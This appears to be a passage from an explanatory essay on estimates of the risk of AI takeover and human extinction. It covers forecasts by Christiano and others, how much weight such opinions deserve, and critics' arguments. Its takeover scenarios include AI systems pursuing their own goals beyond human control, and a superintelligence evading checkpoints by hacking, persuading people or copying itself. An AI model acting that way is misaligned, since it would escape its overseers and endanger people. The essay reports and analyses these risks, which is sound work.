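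Some well-known researchers have given much higher figures than the 2023 median. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

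The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano on 9 November 2026, the first evening of the AI Safety Foundation's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He considered a takeover "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development and lower the risk, but said it would still be exceptionally high.

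A week later he gave shorter-term figures in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The two statements are reasonably consistent, since a constant risk of about 21% a year gives a risk of about 50% over three years. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

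His forecast is for takeover, not extinction. He told the audience it was reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he also objected to the loss of human self-determination if they survived. The probability of extinction through a takeover is his figure multiplied by the probability that a takeover would lead to extinction.

Sceptics often give no number. In 2024, for instance, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea that AI would destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Numerical estimates vary. The superforecasters gave 1% by 2070, while Ord gave 10% for unaligned AI over a century. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming human-level AI arrived by 2070. The longer period and added assumption made a large difference even within the same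 group.

### What these opinions are worth

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting events like these. The forecasters are also a selected group. Those who think about AI risk full-time were often worried before they started, as Carlsmith says of himself and his friends, while many AI researchers chose their career because they expected it to do good. Christiano probably knows more than most forecasters about what the leading companies are doing. He helped invent a standard way of training models from human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In a statement at the time, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs 2026), he said the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His statement runs against the company's commercial interest, so it deserves some extra weight, but it is one person's judgement.

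Agreement among estimates is weak evidence if everyone has read the same material. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers surveyed. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models probably learned from much of the same published text. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Human experts' estimates are also less independent when they rely on one another's arguments, though the problem is milder.

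The probability people start with also matters a great deal when the evidence is indirect, because people who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions. Suppose two people agree that the evidence is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If one started at 1% and the other at 50%, the first should now be at about 5% and the second at about 83%.

Expert opinion is good evidence that the risk is worth taking seriously, since a large share of the people who build these systems put it at 10% or higher. But it doesn't help much in choosing between 5% and 50%.

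### Common arguments against the risk

Many critics argue against worrying about the risk without estimating it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess three of their arguments and find none of them convincing. (One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger.)

The "distraction" argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Even if the argument were right, it would not change any probability in the tables above, because talk of a real danger can also draw attention away from other harms.

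Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so guarding against these familiar faults would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that some disasters might come from many researchers each acting reasonably. If that also counts as a human fault, then every technological disaster comes from human faults, and the argument no longer provides guidance. People may also need to study extreme scenarios to find out which faults matter most.

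The "checkpoints" argument bears most directly on the probability. Before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build a superintelligence, automate the economy and give up control of weapons or resources, and they could refuse at each point. Swoboda and colleagues think refusal would come too late once a superintelligence existed, because it could get past the remaining barriers by hacking, persuading people or copying itself. They see more hope in refusing to build one, but doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

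Their reply is strongest if the takeover is sudden. If AI gained influence gradually, through systems that were not vastly more intelligent than people, the later checkpoints could still work. If five checkpoints each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a disaster, together they would stop it about 97% of the time. But competition might cause all five to fail together, in which case they would protect people little better than one would.
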